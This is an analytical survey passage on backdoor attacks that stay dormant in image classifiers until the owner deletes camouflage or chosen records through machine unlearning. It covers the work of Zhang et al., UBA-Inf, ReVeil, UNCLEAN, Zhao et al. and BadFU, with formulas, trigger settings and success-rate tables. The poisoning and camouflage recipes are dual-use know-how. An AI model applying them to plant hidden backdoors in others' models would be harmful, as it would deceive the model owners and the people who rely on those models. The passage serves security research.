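When the hidden behaviour is a backdoor, the camouflage has to suppress the trigger's effect on any image, instead of correcting a single prediction. The attacker in *Hidden Poison* knows the target image in advance and can check on a private model whether the camouflage corrects it. A backdoor attacker may later put the trigger on any image from any class, so the camouflage also has to work on images that are not in anyone's training data. It seldom works on all of them, so experimenters report the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the deletion.

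A backdoor is in one way easier to camouflage than the attack in *Hidden Poison*, where the attacker keeps the target image out of the training data and has to imitate its effect with gradients. A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger and can put it directly on correctly labeled camouflage images, which requires no gradients or copy of the victim's model.

### Two labels for one trigger

The attacker starts with images from classes other than the target class $y_t$ and adds the trigger to all of them. Some get the label $y_t$ and form the poison set. The others keep their true labels and form the camouflage set:

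$$P=\{(B(x_i),\,y_t)\},\qquad C=\{(B(x_j),\,y_j)\}$$

As before, $B(x)$ is $x$ with the trigger added. Training on $P$ alone teaches the model to predict $y_t$ when it sees the trigger. Training on $C$ teaches it to ignore the trigger and classify the rest of the image. The two sets give triggered images conflicting labels, and deleting $C$ leaves only the labels from $P$.

A simplified calculation shows how the balance depends on the sizes of the two sets. Let there be $p$ poison and $c$ camouflage images, and suppose that nothing but the labels distinguishes them. Let $q$ be the probability that the model assigns to $y_t$ on a triggered image, with the rest going to the true class. The cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, is then

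$$-p\log q\;-\;c\log(1-q)$$

on the attacker's images, and it is lowest at $q=p/(p+c)$. When the camouflage outnumbers the poison, $q$ is below one half and the model prefers the true class. Once the victim has deleted all the camouflage, $c=0$ and $q=1$.

Exact unlearning leaves the ordinary backdoored model $A(D\cup P)$, so better camouflage can lower the ASR before the deletion but cannot raise it afterwards.

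### Deleting the camouflage step by step

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, built an attack that uses these competing labels. They call the camouflage "mitigation" data. Their attacker only contributes images and later asks for some of them to be deleted. The attacker does not know the victim's architecture or parameters, sees none of the other training data and trains no surrogate model.

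The trigger is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner, where most of the images show only background. Zhang and colleagues add it with the formula

$$B_\alpha(x)=(1-m)\odot x+\alpha\,m\odot\delta$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, $\delta$ is the white pattern, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\alpha$ sets the trigger's strength. They used $\alpha=0.5$ for greyscale poison images and $0.7$ for colour ones. A weaker trigger is harder to see but takes more poison images to plant. They recommend a larger $\alpha$ for the camouflage, because a model that has learned to ignore a bright square will more readily ignore a dim one.

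The experiments used four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign) and CIFAR-10. The victim deleted the camouflage samples a tenth at a time and retrained the model from scratch after each deletion. The table lists the attack success rate (ASR) at several stages, averaged over five runs.

| Camouflage deleted | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
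|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.84% | 1.90% | 5.09% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 16.83% | 6.56% | 22.07% | 5.24% |
| 80% | 58.91% | 24.84% | 45.50% | 40.17% |
| 90% | 81.25% | 44.47% | 58.87% | 57.87% |
| All | 93.92% | 88.95% | 78.03% | 77.66% |
| *Poison / camouflage images* | 50 / 150 | 50 / 100 | 300 / 600 | 300 / 100 |

Benign accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the clean model's throughout. Before any deletions, the attack success rate (ASR) was low enough for the backdoor to count as dormant, or nearly so. The first half of the deletions raised the ASR by 9.61 points on average, and the second half raised it by another 71.97. On Fashion-MNIST, deleting the last ten camouflage images from a training set of about 60,000 raised it from 44% to 89%.

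The simplified calculation partly explains this. After the victim has deleted a share $r$ of the camouflage, $q=p/(p+(1-r)c)$, which passes one half when the remaining camouflage no longer outnumbers the poison. On MNIST, the calculation puts this at $r=2/3$, and the measured ASR passed 50% between 70% and 80% deletion. On the other datasets, ASR passed 50% later than the calculation predicts, and on CIFAR-10 the camouflage suppressed a poison set three times its size. Each camouflage image there evidently had more effect than each poison image, possibly because its trigger was stronger.

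An attacker might spread the deletion over many small requests to look harmless. If the victim grants only half of them, most triggered images still get their correct labels.

Zhang and colleagues also built a version that targets one image. They made noisy copies of it, gave five the attacker's label and ten or fifteen the true label, and then had the victim delete the correctly labelled ones. The ASR rose from 0 to 100% on all four datasets, measured on the original image and 50 new noisy copies. This attack is much more reliable than the clean-label attack in *Hidden Poison*, but the attacker has to submit near-copies of the target with the wrong label. In the moderation example, that would mean uploading the politician's picture several times, marked "safe", before the election.

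### Camouflage shaped by influence functions

*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) aims for camouflage that suppresses more of the backdoor per image and also works when the victim uses approximate unlearning. The victim is a cloud service that trains on its users' data, and the attacker is an ordinary user who can query the model but cannot look inside it. Unlike in Zhang and colleagues' work, the attacker has a surrogate model and some data for the same task. In the experiments, the surrogate was ConvNeXt-tiny, a publicly available network pretrained on ImageNet, and the data was 10% of the victim's own training set, reserved for this purpose. An attacker who had to collect similar data elsewhere might do worse.

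The camouflage starts as triggered images with their true labels, an idea that Huang and colleagues took from a method for removing backdoors. The attacker then improves these images in eight rounds. Each round begins by fine-tuning the last layers of the surrogate on the auxiliary data, the poison and the current camouflage. The attacker next uses an influence function to estimate how a small change to a camouflage image would alter the surrogate's loss on the poison images:

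$$I(x_j)=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{z\in P}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_s)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L\big((x_j,y_j),\theta_s\big)$$

Here $\theta_s$ are the surrogate's parameters. The formula resembles the one for deleting a training point, except that its last factor measures how the camouflage image's gradient changes when its pixels change. The poison images carry the attacker's label, so a higher loss on them means that the model is less inclined to obey the trigger. The attacker therefore moves each pixel a little in the direction of the sign of $I$:

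$$x_j\;\leftarrow\;\Pi\big(x_j+\eta\,\operatorname{sign} I(x_j)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ is 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, and $\Pi$ limits the total change to at most 2, compared with 16 in *Hidden Poison*. Each round repeats this update 40 times per image. Influence estimates are unreliable in deep networks, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, but the attacker needs only a useful direction for each pixel, not an accurate size.

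A CIFAR-10 experiment used a patch trigger like that of Zhang and colleagues, with 600 poison images and 200 camouflage images. (One passage in *UBA-Inf* mentions 400 poison images, but the tables list 600.) The ASR was 21.94% before deletion and 100% after full retraining, while benign accuracy was about 93% both times. The ASR again rose slowly at first, reaching 32.81% with half the camouflage deleted and 86.92% with nine tenths deleted.

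Huang and colleagues also reimplemented the attack of Zhang and colleagues and ran both attacks with the same numbers of images. The fourth dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Zhang and colleagues, before | *UBA-Inf*, before | Zhang and colleagues, after | *UBA-Inf*, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.71% | 21.94% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | 90.14% | 29.42% | 100% | 100% |
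| GTSRB | 28.44% | 22.15% | 99.63% | 99.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 37.95% | 16.57% | 88.73% | 92.26% |

The rates after full retraining are nearly equal, as expected if the camouflage no longer has any effect. Before deletion, the influence-shaped camouflage was better by 6 to 61 points. With two approximate unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, *UBA-Inf* reached an ASR of 80% and 84%, while the older attack reached 50% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues had not designed the older attack for such methods, so Huang and colleagues had to adapt it.

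This comparison weakens but doesn't refute the 2023 results. Zhang and colleagues reported a starting ASR of 4.84% on MNIST and 0.45% on CIFAR-10, far below the 90.14% and 36.71% in the table. The designers of the rival attack ran the comparison. They used different networks from Zhang's team, and about five times as many poison images on MNIST and twice as many on CIFAR-10. Plain competing labels can apparently hide a backdoor well when carefully tuned to one set-up, but not reliably in another.

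The attack did not depend much on the choice of surrogate. Huang and colleagues tested each of three surrogates with each of three victim networks on CIFAR-10. In all nine pairings, the attack success rate was 16–28% before deletion and 75–90% after approximate unlearning.

Huang and colleagues also studied services that keep training on new data, where an ordinary backdoor fades because the new images contain no trigger. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the ASR of an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% about 20 epochs (passes through the data) after the last poison images arrived. When the attacker had also contributed camouflage and had it deleted at that point, the ASR jumped back up and took about 80 epochs to fall below 50% again. They describe this as a fourfold gain in persistence. Reviving a faded backdoor is useful to an attacker, but this one had not stayed dormant until the deletion,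 because its ASR had been above 50% before it faded.

### Camouflage made with random noise

Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos designed *ReVeil* for an attacker who can only contribute data. They give the example of a company that trains a face-recognition system on pictures from the public internet and lets no outsider query it. Their attacker has no surrogate and no auxiliary data, only the images to be submitted. Each camouflage image is a triggered image with random noise added and its true label kept:

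$$\big(B(x_j)+\eta_j,\;y_j\big),\qquad \eta_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is independent for every pixel, with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the main experiments $\sigma$ was 0.001, and the camouflage set was five times as large as the poison set.

Alam and colleagues tested four triggers: a checkerboard patch, a slight reduction in the number of colours, a slight warping of the image and a pattern in its frequency components. They used a different network for each of four datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Tiny-ImageNet and the 100-class CIFAR-100). The table gives the average ASR over the four triggers. The victim always deleted the camouflage by exact unlearning.

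| Dataset | Poison only | With camouflage | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.06% | 17.89% | 99.31% |
| GTSRB | 97.56% | 6.62% | 96.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.65% | 9.24% | 93.75% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95.96% | 11.57% | 95.23% |

The first and last columns differ by less than two points, which is good evidence that exact unlearning restores the ordinary backdoor almost fully.

The noise seems to contribute little. For the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the ASR before deletion was 17.70% at $\sigma=0.001$ and only 20.55% with noise a hundred times weaker. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a $\sigma$ of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would round away most of that noise and all of the weaker noise. Alam and colleagues explain the optimum as a balance between too little noise to influence the model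 and so much that the model fits irrelevant details. Only the claim about too much noise has clear support, since a $\sigma$ of 0.1 raised the ASR to 33.61%. The true labels on the triggered images probably account for nearly all of the suppression, as in the attack of Zhang and colleagues.

The number of camouflage images has a much larger effect. With as many camouflage as poison images, the four triggers had an ASR of 52% to 63% on CIFAR-10, and with five times as many they had 17% to 19%. The poison images' share of the two groups, given by the formula $p/(p+c)$, is 50% in the first case and 16.7% in the second. The networks therefore behaved more as if they divided triggered images between the two labels in proportion than as if they always chose the more probable label, which would have brought the ASR close to zero in the second case. A network that has memorised its training images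 could do this by giving each new triggered image the label of the most similar training image. The averages on the other datasets are lower than the formula predicts, so the agreement on CIFAR-10 may be partly a coincidence.

The attacker has to contribute a lot of data because the attack uses five camouflage images for every poison image. The poison set was 1% of the clean data for the patch trigger, 2% for the frequency trigger, 3% for the colour trigger and 10% for the warping trigger. On CIFAR-10, the patch attack therefore requires 500 poison and 2,500 camouflage images. The warping attack requires 5,000 poison and 25,000 camouflage images, so the attacker supplies more than a third of the combined training set and then asks for most of that contribution to be deleted. The warping trigger also lowered the victim model's benign accuracy by about 3.5%, measured after the deletion. An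 attacker who can supply only a few hundred images, or who needs the deletion request to look routine, could not use these settings.

### Deleting ordinary records instead

*Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang et al., 2024) describes an attack that activates a backdoor without camouflage samples. The attacker first plants a backdoor too weak to work well, then strengthens it by having the victim delete chosen records. The trigger is a pattern in an image's middle and high frequencies, faint enough to be hard to see. The attacker adds it only to images that already belong to the target class, so all labels stay correct.

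The attacker also contributes many ordinary images and later selects a forget set $F$ from everything they contributed, $D_a$. The selection solves

$$\min_{F\subseteq D_a}\;0.3\sum_{(x,y)}L\big(f_{\text{after}}(x),y\big)+\sum_{(x,y)}L\big(f_{\text{after}}(B(x)),y_t\big)+\gamma\,|F|$$

where the sums run over test images that the attacker holds. The first term keeps the model accurate after the deletion, the second makes it obey the trigger, and the third keeps the request small. Choosing images one by one would take too long, so Liu and colleagues give each image a weight between 0 and 1, adjust the weights by gradient descent and delete the images whose weight ends above 0.5.

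In the main experiments, the victim uses gradient ascent on the forget set. The attacker knows this method, and in the strongest version also knows the victim's full model, so they can calculate which deletions will push the parameters towards the backdoor. The harm comes largely from the unlearning update itself, rather than from the data left in the training set as with camouflage, so exact retraining would not necessarily cause the same harm. Liu and colleagues did test SISA with five shards, but with 3% poison and an attacker who also knew the shard models and which shards held the attacker's data. Another of their attacks poisons no data.

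On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) before the deletion was 23.0% with 0.5% of the data poisoned, 31.0% with 0.75% and 37.4% with 1%. These rates make the backdoor weak at this stage rather than dormant, the term Liu and colleagues use. After the deletion, the ASR ranged from 45.0% to 86.3%. The highest ASR came from an attacker who had contributed half of the training data, and that attack lowered benign accuracy from 90.8% to 79.4%.

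To check that the choice of records mattered, Liu and colleagues also deleted the same number of the attacker's images at random. The ASR was then between 13% and 31%, so the selection causes the activation. Accuracy also fell after the random deletions, to between 75% and 88%, which suggests much of the drop comes from running gradient ascent on 1.6% to 6.4% of the training set.

In a more realistic test, the attacker could only query the model and trained a copy on its answers. When the attacker had 40% of the training data, the attack success rate after deletion was 49% to 77%, depending on the architectures of the model and the copy. Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. later developed a related attack (*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, 2025) that spreads a weak signal over several classes and amplifies it by deleting unpoisoned samples.

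### The four designs compared

The table uses each team's own CIFAR-10 results. Shares are relative to the clean data, except in the attack by Liu and colleagues, where the attacker is one of the original contributors. The networks and triggers differ, so the rates can't be used to rank the attacks.

| Design | What the attacker needs | Labels on the attacker's points | Share of data | Points deleted | ASR before → after |
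|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Only their own images | Poison wrong, camouflage correct | 0.8% | Camouflage | 0.45% → 77.66% |
| *UBA-Inf*, patch trigger | Similar data and a surrogate | Poison wrong, camouflage correct | 1.6% | Camouflage | 21.94% → 100% |
| *ReVeil*, average of four triggers | Only their own images | Poison wrong, camouflage correct | 6% to 60% | Camouflage | 17.89% → 99.31% |
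| Liu and colleagues, gradient ascent | The victim's model and unlearning method | All correct | 10% to 50%, of which a small part poisoned | Selected records | 23–37% → 45–86% |

Zhang and colleagues removed the need for the victim's gradients, which had limited *Hidden Poison*. Huang and colleagues made the same number of camouflage samples more effective and extended the attack to approximate unlearning, but their method needs auxiliary data and a surrogate model. Alam and colleagues present removing those two requirements as their main advance. However, Zhang and colleagues had needed neither, and *ReVeil* omits their work from its comparison of earlier attacks. Compared with the 2023 attack, *ReVeil* adds evidence that plain camouflage also hides stronger and less visible triggers, if the attacker can supply enough of it.

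Later work gives stronger evidence that deletion activates these backdoors than that they are hidden beforehand. Three teams found that exact unlearning brings a camouflaged backdoor to nearly full strength, and *BadFU* (2025) extends the method to federated learning, where many clients jointly train one model. But when Huang and colleagues reran the 2023 experiments, the attack success rates before deletion were not as low as first reported. *ReVeil* compares its assumptions with those of *UBA-Inf*, but not its success rates.

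Apart from those 2023 results, the backdoors in the table are not strictly dormant, because their ASR starts at roughly 20% or more, far above the 1% or so of a clean model. Huang and colleagues justify such rates by noting that Neural Cleanse, a program that searches a model for triggers, usually missed backdoors with an ASR below 30%. But a person who already suspected the trigger would find it after testing a few images.

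Deleting the camouflage samples also ends the concealment. Zhang and colleagues concede that their attack gradually turns into an ordinary backdoor, which existing detection methods can find if the victim is willing to rerun them after every deletion. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, Song, Zhao and colleagues criticize earlier attacks of this kind more broadly for leaving persistent traces that static analysis may detect. Camouflage attacks can't avoid leaving one such trace, because the poison images have to stay in the training data for the backdoor to work.

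In most versions those remaining images have wrong labels, so a person who checked the training data would find a stop sign marked as a speed limit even if they missed the trigger. Huang and colleagues showed that camouflage also works with two existing clean-label triggers, for which the poison consists of target-class images with the trigger added. On CIFAR-10, a pattern of faint stripes had an ASR of 8.61% before deletion and 89.59% after, with the same number of attacker images as the patch trigger. The stripes were better hidden than the patch before deletion and only slightly weaker after it.

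Results on other datasets were less consistent. On MNIST, deletion raised the stripe attack's success rate from 0.23% to 99.68%, but the poison made up 8% of the training data. Each digit accounts for only about a tenth of MNIST, so the attacker needs about four fifths as many poison images as there are images in the target class. The second clean-label trigger, which combines a patch with a perturbation that makes the image harder to recognise, reached only 5.15% on the traffic signs after deletion.

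## Dormant triggers with correct labels and valid deletion requests

Most camouflaged backdoors depend on wrong labels, and some related attacks depend on deletion requests that a careful service would refuse. Zhao and colleagues try to avoid both weaknesses. They require every image the attacker submits to have its correct label, and they let the attacker delete only records that the attacker submitted and the owner used in training. The forget set $F$ must therefore satisfy $F\subseteq D_a$, where $D_a$ is the attacker's share of the training set.

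### Why correct labels weaken a backdoor

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) tested an ordinary backdoor attack with correct labels, adding the trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class. The attack mostly failed. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 50% for only one choice of target class. The model could classify the poisoned images from their ordinary content, so training did little to make it rely on the trigger.

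A correctly labeled image does little to teach the model a trigger if the model already classifies it confidently. With cross-entropy loss, each image pushes up the score of its labeled class with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that class. For a bird labeled "bird" that the model recognises with $p=0.99$, the strength is only 0.01. For a truck labeled "bird", $p$ starts near zero, so the push stays close to full strength until the model learns a feature that predicts the label, and the trigger is the easiest one to learn.

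Correct labels also mean that the poison and the camouflage no longer compete, because a model can ignore the trigger and still classify every image correctly. This makes the trigger easy to keep dormant but hard to activate. After the deletion, the trigger appears only on target-class images, so it reliably indicates that class, but the model still doesn't need it to classify those images correctly.

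Turner and colleagues dealt with this by perturbing the poison images to make their content harder to recognise. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) used gradient matching instead. It perturbed target-class images until their training gradient resembled that of triggered images labelled as the target class, so the trigger never appears in the training data. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images altered assigned 85.27% of triggered images from one chosen source class to the target class. Despite its name, Sleeper Agent is active as soon as training ends.

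The label condition is realistic because the victim may label the data, as Souri and colleagues point out, which prevents the attacker from using wrong labels. Wrong labels are also easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each fitted its label. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. Camouflage does not protect against this check, because the screening classifier never trains on the attacker's images.

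### What a valid request may name

Many approximate unlearning methods do not check whether the model was trained on the images to be forgotten. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much damage an attacker can do by exploiting this. The attacker slightly altered some training images and asked the model's owner to forget the altered copies. When the attacker had full access to a CIFAR-10 model and the owner used gradient ascent for unlearning, forgetting ten such images lowered accuracy on the remaining training data by an average of 90.68 percentage points.

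That attack needed no poisoned training data. An attacker whose deletion requests must name genuine records has a harder task, because the images have to be in place before the victim's model is trained. The attacker has to predict both how the model will turn out and how a later deletion will change it.

It is hard to check that a deletion request matches the training data, because an honest user may send a re-saved copy of a picture with slightly different pixels, and the owner has to allow for this. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested six ways of comparing a request with the training data, including image hashes and pixel distances. When the attacker made only small alterations, the checks often did worse than chance, because the malicious copies were closer to the originals than honest copies saved as JPEG files.

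They suggest that the owner use the submitted image only to find the closest stored one, and delete that. This guarantees that the forget set lies inside the training set. To establish who supplied the stored image, the owner also needs a log of contributors. A service with user accounts can keep such a log, but a company that collects images from the public internet may not have one.

A valid deletion request can still harm a model. Huang, Liu and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten genuine CIFAR-10 training images and used gradient ascent to unlearn each set. Unlearning the worst set left the model with an error of 30.9% on the remaining data, compared with 3.8% for a normal set.

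### Earlier attacks that met both conditions

The poisoning attack of Liu and colleagues uses correct labels and valid deletion requests. Its weakness is a high attack success rate (ASR) before the deletion. Zhao and colleagues write that earlier deletion-activated backdoors generally relied on wrong or manipulated labels, and they incorrectly include the work of Liu and colleagues in that group.

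Their other attack meets the conditions most simply, because the attacker submits only ordinary images. The attacker later chooses which of them to delete and computes a faint trigger for the model that the deletion will produce. When an attacker who had supplied 10% of CIFAR-10 had 2.1% of the training set deleted by gradient ascent, the attack reached an ASR of 72.3%, and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 87.1%. Deleting random images and using a random trigger gave an ASR of 1.8%.

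This comparison changes both the trigger and the model. A computed perturbation can cause errors even in a model that nobody has tampered with, so the deletion may not account for all of the 72.3%. Testing the computed trigger on the original model as well would separate the two effects, but Liu and colleagues report no such test.

The targeted attack in *Hidden Poison* also used correct labels and deleted only the attacker's own images. *UBA-Inf* did the same when it used clean-label triggers. Both conditions therefore predate the 2026 preprint, which combines them with a design meant to lower the attack success rate before deletion.

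### UNCLEAN

Arazzi and colleagues published an attack called UNCLEAN in June 2025. The attacker adds a weak trigger to images from several classes, leaves their labels unchanged, and waits for the owner to train the model. The attacker then asks the owner to forget the versions of those images without the trigger. Nothing in the request is poisoned, so scanning the forget set for triggers would not reveal the attack.

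The attack probably works because a model can classify a triggered picture by its content or by its trigger. An update that makes the model worse at classifying the clean picture weakens its use of the content, so its decision depends more on the trigger.

UNCLEAN is only partly dormant. Arazzi and colleagues report that its attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 before deletion was 28.3% in their main results and 39.1% in an ablation, a test that removes parts of the method. When Zhao and colleagues reimplemented the attack and used sharded retraining, the ASR was 14.28% before deletion and 83.49% after.

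Zhao and colleagues criticise UNCLEAN because its deletion requests name data outside the attacker's own training records. If the attacker submitted the triggered picture in place of the clean one, the clean one was never in the training data. A service that deleted the closest stored image instead of rejecting the request would probably delete the triggered copy, removing some of the poison.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that deletes the same number of images, but only ones used in training. Its attack success rate after sharded retraining was 76.73%, about seven points lower than the original's, and under one approximate method it did slightly better than the original. Limiting deletions to training images therefore had little effect on the attack's strength in these tests, and would mainly affect whether a service accepts the request.

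### Two generators and a simulated deletion

Zhao and colleagues make their images with two neural networks, called generators, which each output a perturbation for a given image. The trigger generator makes a different trigger for each image. The attacker removes the fine detail from the perturbation, adds the rest to the image and blurs the result slightly, so that the change is smooth. The poison set consists of images of the target class altered in this way.

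To build the camouflage set, the attacker takes images from the other classes and adds the trigger perturbation to each. The attacker then passes each result to the camouflage generator, adds the generator's smoothed output as well, and keeps the true label.

The attacker trains the generators in rounds:

1. Craft poison and camouflage with the current generators and mix them into the training data.
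2. Train a surrogate model on the mixture.
3. Pick some of the camouflage images and apply an unlearning method to remove them from the surrogate.
4. Use the surrogate before and after this deletion to score the generators, and adjust both.

As in *Hidden Poison*, Zhao and colleagues describe this as a bilevel problem but avoid solving it exactly. In the last step, they hold both surrogate models fixed and calculate only how changing the images would alter the scores. They ignore how the change would have affected training and rely on the next round to correct for that.

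Four losses guide the trigger generator. The latent loss is low when the surrogate before deletion gives triggered images their true class. The activation loss, which has the largest weight, is low when the surrogate after deletion gives them the target class. A visibility loss penalises large changes to the pixels. A non-adversarial loss is low when a model trained on clean data classifies triggered images correctly. This discourages perturbations that would fool any model, which was the problem with the no-poison attack of Liu and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a clean model assigned 3.93% of triggered images to the target class.

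The camouflage generator has four losses of its own. The label-preserving loss requires the pre-deletion surrogate to classify camouflage images correctly. The visibility loss keeps the added perturbation small. The margin loss uses a separate model, which the attacker has trained on poison without camouflage so that the trigger works on it. Even in this model, an image's true class should score higher than the target class by a set amount. The last loss has the largest weight and concerns gradients.

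### The gradient-opposing loss

Let $x$ be an image from class $y$, $x^{d}$ the same image with the trigger perturbation added, and $C(x)$ the finished camouflage image. Zhao and colleagues compute two gradients on the surrogate before deletion, whose parameters are $\theta$:

$$g_c=\nabla_\theta L\big((C(x),y),\theta\big),\qquad g_b=\nabla_\theta L\big((x^{d},y_t),\theta\big)$$

A training step against $g_c$ teaches the model the true class of the camouflage image. A step against $g_b$ would teach it to obey the trigger. The gradient-opposing loss is

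$$\mathcal L_{\text{opp}}=1+\frac{\langle g_c,\,g_b\rangle}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

*Hidden Poison* and *Sleeper Agent* both match gradients by minimising one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Here the loss is one plus the cosine, because the attacker wants the camouflage to counteract the backdoor, so it is 0 when the gradients point in opposite directions.

With only two classes, using an unaltered triggered image as camouflage would already make the loss zero, because the gradients for the two labels of the same image always point in opposite directions. With ten classes they generally do not, so the camouflage generator has room to reduce the loss.

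The opposition can help the attacker twice. Write $L_b$ for the loss on $x^d$ under the attacker's label, and $\omega$ for the angle between the gradients. By the same first-order calculation as for gradient matching, a training step on the camouflage image raises $L_b$ when the cosine is close to $-1$, and the model becomes less inclined to obey the trigger. If the owner later forgets the camouflage image by gradient ascent, with a step of size $\beta$, the sign changes:

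$$L_b(\theta+\beta g_c)\;\approx\;L_b(\theta)+\beta\,\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|\cos\omega$$

Now $L_b$ falls. The deletion removes the suppression and also pushes the model towards the backdoor, much as a training step on mislabeled poison would. Zhao and colleagues mention only the removal. The extra push requires an update along the gradient of the deleted images, so retraining does not produce it.

The attacker needs a surrogate close to the victim's architecture and enough similar data to train it. The published algorithm takes the training set as an input, which a contributor wouldn't normally have. Zhao and colleagues also report that when the surrogate and the victim have different architectures, ASR is low before deletion and high after it. The visibility losses penalize visible changes but don't set a fixed limit per pixel, as *Hidden Poison* did, and the only evidence that the labels still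 look right is sample images.

### Comparison under sharded retraining

In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, the attacker supplied 500 poison and 1,500 camouflage images, together 4% of the training set, and then had 250 camouflage images deleted. The owner used SISA with two shards. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Activation gap | Benign accuracy before → after |
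|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 8.91% | 89.01% | 80.10 | 91.39% → 90.82% |
| *UBA-Inf* | 14.69% | 89.32% | 74.63 | 92.24% → 91.04% |
| UNCLEAN, original | 14.28% | 83.49% | 69.21 | 90.01% → 89.84% |
| UNCLEAN, training records only | 15.78% | 76.73% | 60.95 | 88.57% → 88.69% |
| Sleeper Agent with added camouflage | 37.63% | 99.40% | 61.77 | 92.65% → 91.47% |

The new attack has the lowest ASR before deletion and the largest increase afterward. *UBA-Inf* and Sleeper Agent reach a higher ASR after deletion but are less dormant before it. The pattern was similar on ImageNet-10, a set of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, where ASR rose from 10.67% to 80.30% for the new attack and from 17.22% to 84.81% for *UBA-Inf*.

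Zhao and colleagues adapted the rival attacks, and their choices affect the ranking. Sleeper Agent has no camouflage, so they added triggered images with random noise and correct labels. Its 37.63% result therefore depends on their improvised camouflage as much as on the original attack.

For *UBA-Inf* they used the trigger of Turner and colleagues instead of the faint stripes. With the stripes, Huang, Mao and Zhong had reached 8.61% before deletion and 89.59% after on CIFAR-10, almost the same result as the new attack. The two teams used different set-ups, so the figures do not prove that the attacks are equal, but the new attack's lead over *UBA-Inf* in the table may come from the choice of trigger.

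### What the camouflage generator contributes

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of their method to see which mattered. The owner used gradient ascent in these runs, so the full method starts at 12.67% instead of 8.91%.

| Version | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12.67% | 87.87% |
| Without the camouflage generator | 61.74% | 69.41% |
| Without the activation loss | 23.48% | 73.76% |
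| Without the gradient-opposing and margin losses | 25.48% | 63.76% |

Without the camouflage generator, the backdoor is active from the start, with an ASR of 61.74% before deletion. A generator trained without the gradient-opposing and margin losses lowers this to 25.48%, and adding those losses lowers it by another 13 points, so most of the suppression does not depend on them. The losses have a larger effect after deletion, when they raise the ASR by 24 points. This fits the calculation above, in which opposed gradients make gradient ascent push the model towards the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues removed the two losses together, so we can't tell from this test how much each contributes.

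The ablation also makes the 89.01% ASR reported under sharded retraining harder to explain. After the owner deletes 250 camouflage images, SISA still retrains on the other 1,250, or 2.5 for every poison image. In the single-network runs, the ASR before deletion was 21.84% with two camouflage images per poison image and 12.67% with three, so retraining should leave the ASR near those values. Even a single network trained with no camouflage reached only about 61%.

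The generators may have produced a stronger trigger when the attacker trained them against SISA, and two networks each trained on half the data may behave differently from one trained on all of it. These differences would not explain why the original UNCLEAN also gained 69 points. Zhao and colleagues say that UNCLEAN's forget set is not confined to images used in training, and retraining cannot remove an image that was never in the training data. Something in the sharded set-up may raise the ASR whichever images the owner deletes. Deleting ordinary images under SISA would test this, but Zhao and colleagues ran their control deletions only with gradient ascent.

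## Federated learning, offline reinforcement learning and language models

The attacks described so far all target image classifiers whose owner holds the whole training set. The mechanism does not obviously depend on either condition, since any model that learns from conflicting examples should change when the examples on one side are deleted. Researchers have tested this in federated learning and offline reinforcement learning, but the evidence for language models is only indirect.

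### A malicious client in federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations or devices, called clients, jointly train one model without sharing their data. In each round a central server sends out the current model, every client trains it on its own data, and the server averages the results into a new shared model.

Lu, Hu and colleagues published *BadFU* in August 2025. They imagine hospitals that train a diagnostic model together. One of them wants its own X-rays, marked with a faint pattern, to come out as low-risk so that insurers audit it less. It follows the training protocol throughout and tampers only with its own data, to which it adds a poison set $P$ and a camouflage set $C$. Its training loss then has three parts:

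$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_m}L(x,y)\;+\;\sum_{(x,y)\in P}L(B(x),y_t)\;+\;\sum_{(x,y)\in C}L(B(x),y)$$

Here $D_m$ is the client's clean data. The first part trains the model on the real task, and the other two give triggered images conflicting labels, as in the centralised attacks.

The client sums the three gradients before it sends anything, so the server receives a single update in which the camouflage has already masked much of the poison. Write $g_k$ for client $k$'s gradient on clean data, $p_k$ for its share of all the data, and $g_P$ and $g_C$ for the malicious client's gradients on its two crafted sets. The shared model then moves by

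$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\Big(\sum_k p_k\,g_k+p_m\,(g_P+g_C)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $m$ is the malicious client. Lu and colleagues argue that averaging makes the camouflage more effective than it would be in centralised training, because the other clients' updates dilute the backdoor. But $p_m$ multiplies both gradients, so averaging dilutes the camouflage just as much. They report no centralised run for comparison.

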